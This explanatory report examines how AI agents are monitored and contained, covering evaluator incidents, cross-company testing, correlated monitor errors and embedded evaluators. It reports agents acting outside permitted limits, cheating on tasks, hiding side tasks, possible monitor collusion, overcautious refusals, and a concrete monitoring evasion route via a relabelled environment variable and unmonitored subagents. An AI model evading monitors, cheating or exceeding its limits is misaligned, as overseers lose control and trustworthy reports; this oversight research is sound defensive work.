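On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about the incident in its evaluations. AISI reported the other incident to OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on both incidents the next day. Irregular had paused the evaluations and told OpenAI that it had added safeguards to the test environment and that none of the problems remained active. Semafor later reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

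OpenAI promised to review its own approach to outside testing within weeks. The review would cover:

- how it identifies higher-risk evaluations and agrees on their scope;
- how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards;
- what it expects of testers on isolation, monitoring and the handling of credentials;
- when a test must stop, and how quickly testers must report an incident.

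These controls had been promised but were not yet in place. OpenAI's May guidance to evaluators had instead dealt mainly with how to make results trustworthy. It asked evaluators to state which claim a test supports, describe the tools and budget the agent had, and check for errors that could distort the score. For example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes the model had achieved by cheating.

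The guidance lists unsolvable tasks among these possible errors because they make a model look less capable than it is. At AISI, a task that seemed unsolvable also gave agents a reason to act outside the permitted limits. OpenAI's list of details to include in evaluation reports left out how the tester contained the agents. Yet the conditions OpenAI recommends for finding a model's full abilities, such as strong tools and a large budget, also let an agent do more damage if containment fails. More informative tests of dangerous abilities therefore need stronger containment.

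### Access as a source of risk

Each outside evaluator that runs agents adds a test environment where containment can fail. If each evaluator independently had a 5% chance of a serious containment failure in a year, a developer with four evaluators would face a chance of at least one failure of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The extra evaluators may still be worth having, but the developer should weigh this risk against the problems those evaluators are likely to find.

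Sharing one contractor changes the risk in another way. Suppose that four developers each need a contractor, that each contractor again has a 5% chance of failure, and that a failure affects all of its clients:

| | One shared contractor | Four separate contractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that at least one developer is affected | 5% | 19% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 5% | 0.0006% |
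| Average number of developers affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average is the same, and a shared contractor makes it less likely that anything goes wrong in a given year. Fewer organisations also hold sensitive access, and one repair protects everyone. But when a shared contractor fails, it can fail for all its clients at once, as Irregular did. If it then suspends its tests, they all lose an outside check. A flaw in the tests would be harder to notice, because four developers could receive the same wrong answer and take the matching results as confirmation. Such an error could occur if an accidental internet connection let agents find solutions online.

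Outside testing can also leave an agent with only one set of monitors. OpenAI sometimes agrees to keep none of a tester's data, which protects the tester's methods but leaves OpenAI without transcripts for its own monitors to review afterwards. A separate check on network traffic, like the one that alerted AISI, would provide a backup if the tester's monitoring failed.

In October 2026 three US bodies, including CAISSI, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend allowing agents to reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway, and testing the monitors before relying on them. Operators should also have a policy for shutting the agents down if a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it. The agencies also want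 organisations to use independent outside auditors and to share information about incidents and near misses with the government. An auditor that runs agents would need the same controls as the company it audits.

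## Rival companies and rival models as checkers

A competitor could check a developer's agents by testing the models they run on, or by having its own model monitor them as they work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Having one company's model monitor another's agents is still a proposal, and it assumes that models from different companies make different mistakes.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

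In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

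The testers accessed the models through the public API. Each company switched off some safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. The two companies showed each other their results before publishing to avoid major misunderstandings, and neither claimed to rank the models precisely.

Anthropic had a Claude-based agent play users and invent situations in thousands of simulated conversations. Another Claude model graded the answers, usually without being told which model had written them. The researchers found no egregious misalignment in any model from either company. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers had expected. Every model except o3 flattered users or agreed with them too readily to some degree.

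In SHADE-Arena, the test closest to internal monitoring, the Claude models completed hidden side tasks unnoticed considerably more often than OpenAI's models did. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to Anthropic's test software, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning between steps.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but made up facts more often. On OpenAI's tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, and Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering.

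Each company had built its tests around its own models, which limits what the results can show. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of Anthropic's transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic's set-up was unfamiliar to them. Anthropic also left out tests that require a model's private reasoning. OpenAI replayed conversations that its human testers had devised against its own models, so those conversations could have missed weaknesses in Claude.

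OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. It also valued the unfamiliar test scenarios, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Neither company examined the other's internal agents or their monitors.

### Whether the companies have repeated it

Both companies said they planned to expand joint testing, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped it would become a "regular practice", but Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use could reach more developers.

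Commercial rivalry had already led Anthropic to bar OpenAI from its tools before the reports appeared. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic did this in August because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models.

No second exchange of results appears to have been published. In September 2026 the companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to a report by The Information summarised in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Neither company would keep data from the tests. In November, much of the industry's safety testing still took place inside the companies, according to *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari).

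OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so an agreement on those terms would not have covered it. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* contrasts the plan with giving independent evaluators the same access to a company's systems as an employee. The ban on keeping data would make it harder for a company to use test results to improve its own products, but it would also prevent the company's researchers from going back to an old transcript if a later incident made the transcript look more serious.

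### A rival's model as a continuous monitor

Some AI safety researchers have proposed having one company's model continuously check another company's agents. The model would read records of the agents' usual work and flag catastrophic actions, such as an agent disabling its monitors or copying a model out of the company. To keep each company's secrets from the other, the checking model would run on a secure server belonging to a third party, perhaps a government body or a non-profit.

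Company B would put a copy of its model's weights on the server and instruct the model to help only with catching catastrophic actions. Company A would send its critical code and the records of its agents' work. The model would read this material and issue an alert if it found something dangerous.

If company B's model checked company A's agents, each company would expose something it normally guards closely. A's code and transcripts would show a competitor what A is researching and how. B's weights are the product of its whole training effort, and anyone who stole them could run the model without paying for it. B would also worry that A might use the model for A's own research. A could reassure B by showing it everything the model does, but then B would see A's secrets.

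The researchers who made the proposal suggest a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement has to be exact. "A uses the model only for safety" is too vague to prove, whereas a proof could in principle cover the claim that a particular model, with a particular instruction, read certain files and produced only an alert code. The server would have to guarantee several things:

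- neither company, nor the server's operator, can copy what the other company has deposited;
- the server runs exactly the model and instruction that both companies agreed on;
- nothing leaves the server except short alerts;
- both companies can verify all this without seeing each other's material.

Limiting the monitor to short alerts would protect B better than A's promises could. Suppose the monitor gives each transcript one of eight codes, from "harmless" to "stop this agent now". Each code carries three bits, so 100,000 transcripts a week would produce 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes. A could hardly get useful research code from B's model with so little output, though it might still use the codes to train a monitor of its own. The drawback is that alerts would come without explanations, so A's reviewers would have to find the problem in the transcript themselves.

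The server could not guarantee that A sends every transcript. OpenAI left the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack out of its own chain-of-thought monitoring. If it had also left them out of such an arrangement, a rival's model would have missed them too. The server's operator would need an independent record, such as figures for computing use, to check that the transcripts were complete.

The two companies would also have to agree on who receives the alerts. A could ignore them if it were the only recipient, while sending them to B would show it a competitor's failures as they happen. The server's operator is a better choice, but it would need the right to tell a regulator or A's board when A does nothing.

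Even with all of this in place, B's model might be less capable than the agents it watches, or good at different things. B would have a reason to deposit an older model rather than its best one. If A's own model were much more capable than B's, A might do better to monitor its agents with a second copy of that model, even though the copy might collude with them.

A simpler option is for A to run another company's open-weight model, whose weights are already public, on A's own computers. This needs no secure server and no agreement with a rival. But A would still decide what the monitor reads and what happens to its alerts, so this would add no organisational independence.

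### Giving rivals access to internal models

Another proposal, called internal model transparency, would require any company that uses a model internally to offer the same model to researchers at other companies. Its main purpose is economic, and safety testing would be a side benefit. A company that automates its research with an unreleased model can pull ahead of its competitors, which pushes them to do the same. If competitors can use that model too, the advantage shrinks, and so does the pressure to race.

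In the Hugging Face case, researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind could have tested OpenAI's research model before the attack, whereas METR's investigators could not test it afterwards. But rivals might have missed the problem. The agents misbehaved during long runs, on tasks that were often impossible, and while able to message one another. A few hours of testing on ordinary tasks would have recreated none of these conditions. Testing the model also could not have revealed that OpenAI's monitors were not running.

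The proposal would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by letting lagging companies catch up, as its author concedes. A company could also give its rivals a weakened version of its model or charge them a prohibitive price, and the US government lacks the technical staff to check. The misconfigured tests at the contractor Irregular involved four developers' models, and containment would also be a problem here because every rival that received an unreleased model would be another place where something similar could happen.

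| Arrangement | What the rival works with | What it could find | What it would not see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange of tests, as in 2025 | Public models | Harmful tendencies in test scenarios | Internal models, agents' records, monitors |
| Internal model transparency | Models in internal use | The same tendencies, before any public release | Agents' records, monitors |
| Cross-company monitoring | Agents' records, which only its model reads | Harmful actions during real work | Anything the developer does not send |

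Cross-company monitoring is the only arrangement that would check what the agents actually do, and it depends more than the others on the two companies' models having different blind spots.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time by picking at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had more options, two such models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

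Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and about 7 points more on the second. By the study's estimates, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often on the first leaderboard and about 5 points more on the second.

These percentages do not apply directly to monitors. A monitor that screens transcripts gives one of only two verdicts, so two monitors that are both wrong about a transcript must have given the same wrong verdict. A company choosing a second monitor needs to know how often it would be wrong about the same transcripts as the first.

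Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that comes closer. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two monitors are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of cases. The second monitor then corrects 45% of the first one's errors, half as many as it would if the errors were independent.

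(For yes-or-no verdicts, the measure takes this simple form. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.)

When Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, they found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of this. They also found that AI judges (models that grade other models' answers) gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. The Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

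This bias is a reason not to let a company's model grade models from the same company. It may also have affected Anthropic's side of the 2025 exchange, where Claude graded both Claude and GPT models. If so, o3's good results are even more credible, since the bias would have worked against it.

### Results from newer models

Both studies used models that are now old, but research from 2026 found similar overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three frontier judges from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies were about as strongly correlated as judges from the same company.

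Adding more judges helps only slowly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Averaging the judges' scores would not have helped with those 51, because averaging reduces the effect of mistakes peculiar to one judge but not of mistakes that all the judges share (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

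The figures were even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. That range comes from earlier research, so the gap would probably differ in size if people and models had answered the same questions.

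Some of the overlap may come from the tests themselves. If the official answer to a question is wrong or disputable, several good models will appear to make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It lists disagreement among the human raters and shared habits from training as possible causes, but its data were not enough to separate these causes.

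None of these studies measured how often two monitors miss the same harmful action in an agent's transcript, but their results make it unsafe to assume that another company's model will be independent. Anyone who proposes such a model as a second check should have to show that it catches harmful actions that the first monitor misses.

The studies also concern honest mistakes, so their figures on correlated errors neither support nor weaken the best argument for using a rival's model as a monitor. A monitor might deliberately ignore misconduct by an agent built on the same model, and another company's model would be less likely to share its motive for doing so.

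### A test of monitors that approve payments

An agent that tries to get past its monitors poses a harder problem than a difficult exam question. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studies which monitors fail together under deliberate attack. In the test, an agent proposes to pay a supplier, and several monitors check the payment before it goes through. A monitor can fail by approving a fraudulent payment or by blocking a correct one.

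Zanolini used four small open-weight models, from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google. Each model checked every payment three times, once against the invoice e-mail, once against the company's own record of the supplier and once against the supplier's website. This made twelve monitors, each with a single source of information. Any one source, if correct, was enough to tell whether the payment was right.

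He fixed his hypotheses and pass marks before running the models. His pilot study's main hypothesis failed because he had assumed that the same groups of monitors would fail in both directions. He revised the theory and tested it on 6,560 new cases.

Monitors that read the same source tended to approve the same frauds. Across pairs of monitors, the rank correlation between sharing a source and wrongly approving the same frauds was 0.77. The correlation for sharing a model was −0.21, so using the same model did not make two monitors more likely to approve the same fraud. The experiment's design partly explains this result, because each attack corrupted at most one source and only some of the monitors read that source. Monitors with a correct source could still have approved a fraud for some other reason, but they almost never did.

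Zanolini also ran a sample of the pilot cases on frontier models, though without fixing his predictions first. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all 1,020 comparisons. Gemini 4 Argon differed from them once. The first three models were wrong exactly when the source they were given was wrong. A company would have gained almost nothing by replacing its own model with a rival's, but a monitor reading a second source would have flagged the fraud.

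The task was easy for these models, so their perfect agreement should not be expected in harder work. They differed in how cautious they were. When an invoice seemed to have been tampered with, Opus refused 30% of correct payments, while Astra, Argon and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 refused none.

The usual way to combine the monitors' verdicts is to count votes, sometimes giving more weight to the better monitors. Zanolini proposes approving a payment only if the monitors in favour have read at least two different sources. Two approvals based on different records are then enough, while any number based on the same invoice is not. On attacks not used to set up the rules, both methods let through about 0.1% of frauds, but the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule.

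### Where the language models were not enough

Zanolini also gives a condition for when any rule can work. Let *M* be the whole group of monitors, *A* any set that one attack can cause to approve a bad payment, and *R* any set that one attack can cause to block a good payment. A rule that stops every bad payment and allows every good one exists only if

*A* ∪ *R* ≠ *M* for every possible *A* and *R*.

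If one attack can mislead one set of monitors and another attack can mislead a second set, the two sets must not together include every monitor. Suppose there are three monitors, each with its own source, and an attack can make any one of them approve a fraud. If another attack can make two of them block a correct payment, only the third will approve it. But the third could also be the only one to approve a fraudulent payment, because its source is false. The company would see the same votes in both cases, so no rule could tell them apart.

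In one of the attacks, ten of the twelve language-model monitors each blocked at least half of the correct payments. The other two read the invoice, and one of them still blocked 40%. Zanolini's claim that the twelve could withstand every measured attack therefore failed by the standard he had set in advance, and he reports it as a negative result.

Adding a simple program fixed the problem. It compares the account number, amount and other details of a payment with the company's own record. It does not interpret text, so arguments cannot change its verdict. Under the same attack it still approved correct payments, so those payments had approvals from two sources. With this program as a thirteenth monitor, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best voting rule.

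Zanolini concedes that this task might not need AI monitors. If all three sources were structured records, three fixed-rule programs, one for each record, would be enough. He argues this from theory and did not test the three programs. A fixed rule can do well here because an account number either matches or does not. But it can't read a contract, judge whether a code change is malicious, or notice that a payment matching every record is a duplicate.

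Zanolini's figures come from one invented payment task, and most of them from small models. The source of information may matter less where a monitor has to exercise judgement. Still, the results are a reason for caution about cross-company monitoring, because company A's monitor and company B's model would both read A's transcripts and so, in Zanolini's terms, share one source.

### Choosing a second checker

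A company that already has an AI monitor could add another model, another source of data, a fixed rule or a human reviewer. The best choice depends on why the first monitor fails.

If monitoring fails because the transcripts are missing or wrong, even a better model will not help if it reads the same transcripts. The company needs a record that its agents did not produce. The UK AI Security Institute discovered its own incident through a network alert, and OpenAI's newer monitoring system, which the company described in October 2026, compares transcripts with network records for sensitive work, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). The software developer and blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed network logs to AI monitors and thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had watched its networks closely enough, according to Inc.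 Russia. Such records show that data left a system, but often not why, so somebody still has to read the transcript. Two records are also not independent if the same system produces both.

For actions that an agent should never take, a fixed rule is cheaper and more reliable than a model. A company can block connections to addresses outside an approved list, or require two people to approve any change to the monitoring software. But staff have to anticipate the harmful action when they write the rule, and exceptions to the rule tend to accumulate, as Carlucci and colleagues describe.

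Another model is most useful when the records are sound and the first monitor misjudges them. The company should choose it by how many of the first monitor's errors it corrects, which overall accuracy does not show. For example, the first monitor might miss 10 of 100 test attacks. Candidate X catches 95 of the 100 but only 5 of the 10 that the first monitor missed, while candidate Y catches 85, including 8 of the 10. Y is the better second monitor, even though X catches more attacks on its own. The transcripts of covert attacks from David Rein's three weeks at Anthropic would suit this comparison because someone outside the company devised the attacks.

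The evidence on accuracy suggests that a somewhat weaker model with different tendencies may correct more of a frontier model's errors than another frontier model would, provided it can still follow what the agent is doing. Companies could measure this now with open-weight models, before anyone builds a secure server. If several companies' models missed the same attacks, the server would mainly protect against collusion, and its cost would be harder to justify.

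Human reviewers can judge any kind of action, and they can ask questions that nobody wrote into a prompt. But they are slow, and a reviewer who sees only an AI-written summary may repeat the model's mistakes. Their time is best spent on cases where two independent checks disagree, such as when the transcript shows no internet use but the network log shows outgoing data.

Reviewers should also read some transcripts that no monitor has flagged, since automated checks won't disagree about a harmful act that they all missed. Reviewers would seldom find such an act in a small random sample. If one transcript in a thousand contained one, reviewers who read five unflagged transcripts a week would have about a 23% chance of finding one in a year. They will do better if they concentrate on the riskiest settings, which requires a full list of where the company's agents run.

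## A proposed design for evaluators who work inside a company

Only the company itself is likely to have a full list of the settings in which its agents run, if one exists. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that outside evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices and with access like an employee's. They drew on METR's pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI and set out terms that a developer and an evaluator could agree on before anything goes wrong.

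### Why testing a model from outside is not enough

Most outside evaluators send a model prompts or tasks through an interface and read its responses, which show what it can do and how it tends to behave. But these tests don't involve the systems around an agent working inside the company, such as its login credentials, its sandbox and the monitor that should read its transcript. A fault in any of these doesn't affect the model's responses to evaluators, so prompting the model won't reveal it.

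METR found one such fault at Anthropic, whose monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. The label depended on an environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs), and changing that variable relabelled an agent's traffic so that it was no longer monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Because of another fault, the monitoring missed subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts to do part of its task. Either fault could have let an agent avoid monitoring, even if the agent was no more capable than a model that had passed every outside test.

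If a company built a copy of its systems for evaluators to test remotely, the evaluators would have to trust that the copy matched the original, and the copy would go out of date whenever the company changed a model, a tool or a permission. Remote access is also a security risk, because the evaluator's login details travel over the internet and anyone who broke into the evaluator's network could use them. If evaluators work on site, the company can issue them company laptops and keep the most sensitive material in one room.

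Measurements are still imprecise when evaluators work inside the company. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative beyond the settings tested. Embedded evaluators avoid some of this problem because they test the setting that matters. But Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the proposal, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to many agents, adds sources of variation.

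### The seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an assessment into seven questions. Many of the options are compatible with one another.

| Question | Options | Recommended starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do evaluators examine? | Agent monitoring; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three |
| How do they gather information? | Direct access to systems; contact with staff; documents | All three, with the same access as comparable internal staff |
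| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they have met set criteria; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the company chooses; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
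| Who receives serious findings? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board; a government body | The safety employee, then the board |

The proposal also calls for escalating grave concerns to government if the board has failed to address them, but only as a further step, because this may be hard to agree on while assessments are voluntary.

### What evaluators would examine, and how

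METR's pilot at Anthropic covered much of the proposed assessment of monitoring. As far as the researchers know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of agents' security controls and permissions. In such an assessment, evaluators would tell a capable model to try to break out of a working sandbox, check whether it could obtain credentials or computing power that its task did not need, and review who approves wider permissions. Companies may be reluctant to show evaluators this information because it would also help an attacker.

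To assess alignment, evaluators would need access to the training process. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss this trend, and might see no sign of the behavior at all if later training taught the model to stop writing about it. The researchers therefore want evaluators to test checkpoints, the versions of a model that a company saves during training. They also cite a reward-seeking model that Anthropic trained. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

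Each source of information has a weakness. Direct tests show how a safeguard works in practice, but an attack on a live monitor can raise false alarms or disrupt real work. The company could tag the evaluators' traffic so that its security staff can filter out those alarms, but the tag must be hidden from the monitor, or the test will show only how it treats tagged traffic. Staff know things that nobody has written down, but they may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators cannot see. Documents can show that a company tested its monitor with weak attacks, but lawyers may be slow to release them.

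The proposal recommends parity, meaning that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or, for alignment work, as senior alignment researchers. But an evaluator told only what OpenAI's incident leaders knew in early July would have learned no more than they had about the agents' message board. The proposal also gives evaluators a right to request more access, which may matter more than parity. The company would grant these requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and it would have to tell the evaluator that reason.

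### How long evaluators stay

A fixed end date lets both sides plan their costs, but it gives evaluators a reason to ignore an unexpected lead that would take them past the deadline. A flexible review ends when the evaluators have completed specified tests or reached an agreed level of confidence. The company may argue that the evaluators have done enough when they want to continue. Continuous presence costs the most, but it lets evaluators watch systems change, investigate an incident without negotiating a new contract, and see whether a repair still works months later.

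Suppose that faults in monitoring appear at random times and last until somebody finds them. If evaluators come every 13 weeks, a new fault lasts six and a half weeks on average before the next review starts. If they come once a year, it lasts 26 weeks. Evaluators may find no trace of a fault that appears and disappears between visits.

Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, the proposal combines scheduled reviews with reviews after predefined events, such as a large increase in capability or a change to agents' permissions. Often only the company can see such an event, so evaluators would rely on it to tell them. Unannounced visits, which international nuclear inspectors and drug regulators use, give a company no time to prepare, but they are hard to arrange at an AI developer, where visitors need vetting, laptops and supervision. An evaluator who already works on site can make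 a spot check far more easily.

Nuclear power offers the closest precedent for a permanent presence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has placed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, after a trial that began in 1974, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. They work full-time from an office on the site. Each site has at least two, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector*, and another NRC document sets the usual number at two for sites with one or two reactors and three for sites with three. The inspectors visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks and watch the staff at work. In banking, a federal regulator keeps examiners continuously on site at the largest US institutions, those with assets above $500 billion, according to Charnock and colleagues.

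These precedents support continuous presence, but unlike AI evaluators, resident inspectors work for the plant's government regulator, and the plant's owner cannot send them home. According to an early NRC report to Congress, they also work without an escort and fetch documents themselves. The AI proposal, however, lists escorts as a possible safeguard. If the company supplies the escort, it can see which files an evaluator opens and learn where an inquiry is heading before the evaluator has written anything.

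### The terms of the agreement

The agreement would settle four matters before work begins, including access rights and security rules. Access rights would include a procedure for unforeseen requests. Security rules might require company laptops, activity logs and limits on taking copies off site. These rules can also weaken an evaluator's independence, because a company that stores the evaluator's notes, or screens them before they leave the building, could read draft findings. The proposal warns against excessive control but does not define exactly what counts as excessive.

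The contract would include a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to sue evaluators over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Without it, an evaluator might avoid an aggressive test or soften a conclusion for fear of a lawsuit. The contract would also preserve evaluators' whistleblower rights, which matter most when it gives them no other way to raise concerns outside the company.

Besides its rules on editorial control and conflicts of interest, the proposal discusses rotation and a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join the company or one of its competitors. Charnock and colleagues describe a banking rule that bars certain senior examiners from accepting paid work for one year from an institution they supervised. The rule as they describe it does not cover the institution's rivals, so their proposal goes further. A cooling-off period for the company itself addresses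 the risk that an evaluator who hopes for a job there may go easy on it. Extending the period to competitors addresses the separate risk that a departing evaluator may take secrets to a rival.

### Publication and escalation

If a company keeps an assessment secret, it can still fix the problems evaluators find, but nobody outside can press it to do so. Stating only that a review took place may be worse than saying nothing if readers take it to mean that all is well. A detailed report lets readers judge the evidence, which a summary does not, but it takes more time and work to prepare and is more likely to expose a weakness that attackers could use.

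The proposal discusses an exit clause but leaves it out of the recommended terms. The clause would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had happened. More companies might then take part, but the published results would be open to the same bias as in METR's four-company assessment, from which companies could withdraw. Under the recommended terms, the company could redact sensitive information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The company would also publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the others.

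Serious findings would go first to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the response. That person may want to play down bad news or may lack the authority to order an expensive fix, so serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Charnock and colleagues don't specify how serious a concern must be before an evaluator takes it further. If the agreement between the company and the evaluator didn't specify this either, they could end up arguing about it while a serious concern was waiting to be addressed.

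### One finding, from discovery to published fix

Suppose that a company's data team runs agents overnight through a batch queue, which works through a list of jobs while nobody is watching. The queue is older than the monitoring system, and nobody has connected the two. (The case and its figures are invented.)

An embedded evaluator asks for the previous week's computing logs and monitoring records. The logs show 10 million calls to the company's models, but the monitoring system received only 9.4 million. Engineers say 100,000 of the 600,000 missing calls were duplicates. The other 500,000, or 5% of all calls, came from the queue. The evaluator finds the queue listed under "data processing" in the company's monitoring documents, which explains why staff never counted it as agent activity.

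To rule out an accounting error, the evaluator sends an agent through the queue with instructions to open a decoy password file. No monitor flags it. The evaluator tells the senior safety employee that day, and engineers connect the queue to the monitor within four days.

When the evaluator repeats the test, the monitor now flags the agent, but the flag goes to the inbox of a team that no longer exists. An evaluator who had left after filing a report would have recorded the fault as fixed. The company needs two more days to redirect the flags to people who read them.

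Before the repair, the queue ran unmonitored for at least 22 weeks at 500,000 calls a week, which left at least 11 million transcripts unchecked. The evaluator recommends running the monitor over all of them, but the safety employee refuses because of the cost. Since the agents could alter training data, the evaluator appeals to the board's safety committee, which orders a search of the riskiest tenth and a full search if that finds anything. Under the recommended starting terms, the evaluator can appeal no higher than the board. If the board had refused, the evaluator could have listed the recommendation as outstanding in the public report, but could have gone to a government body only if the agreement allowed it or if whistleblowing rights applied.

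The next quarterly report states that 5% of agent calls went unmonitored for at least 22 weeks, and explains how the evaluator found out, what the company repaired and what it still has to search. The company removes the name of the queue and the details of how to reach it from the report, but it may not remove the 5% or the 22 weeks just because they are embarrassing. The company's response gives a date for finishing the search, and a later report records whether the company met it.

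The evaluator found this gap because the computing logs were complete. The evaluator would have missed agents running on a machine that appeared in neither record, so an evaluator would also want to know how the company tracks its machines.

### Secrets, lawsuits and cost

Companies may fear for their trade secrets, because an evaluator in the office overhears conversations and learns how engineers approach problems, which redaction cannot undo. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating evaluators away from unrelated work, logging what they open and limiting what they take away. They cite European Central Bank inspectors, who work in lockable rooms with read-only access to the inspected bank's systems. They also argue that an evaluator bound by a long enough cooling-off period could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. This is a fair reply to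 the worry about deliberate transfer, but it does less to address carelessness, since each additional person with access could make a mistake.

The legal objection, that inviting evaluators in may create evidence for a future lawsuit, is harder to answer. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company that refuses evaluators has no such report to hand over. The contract can require evaluators to warn the company of a legal demand and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. The researchers accept that companies will otherwise largely have to bear the risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything damaging would be worthless. A law requiring every developer to admit evaluators would remove the disadvantage to volunteers, though each company would still face the legal risk.

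Hosting evaluators also takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. Much of this work resembles taking on a new employee, and standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would reduce it. The researchers expect the benefits to outweigh the burden, citing OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Preventing one incident on that scale could save enough to fund a great deal of evaluation, but nobody yet knows how many incidents embedded evaluators would prevent.

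### Too few evaluators

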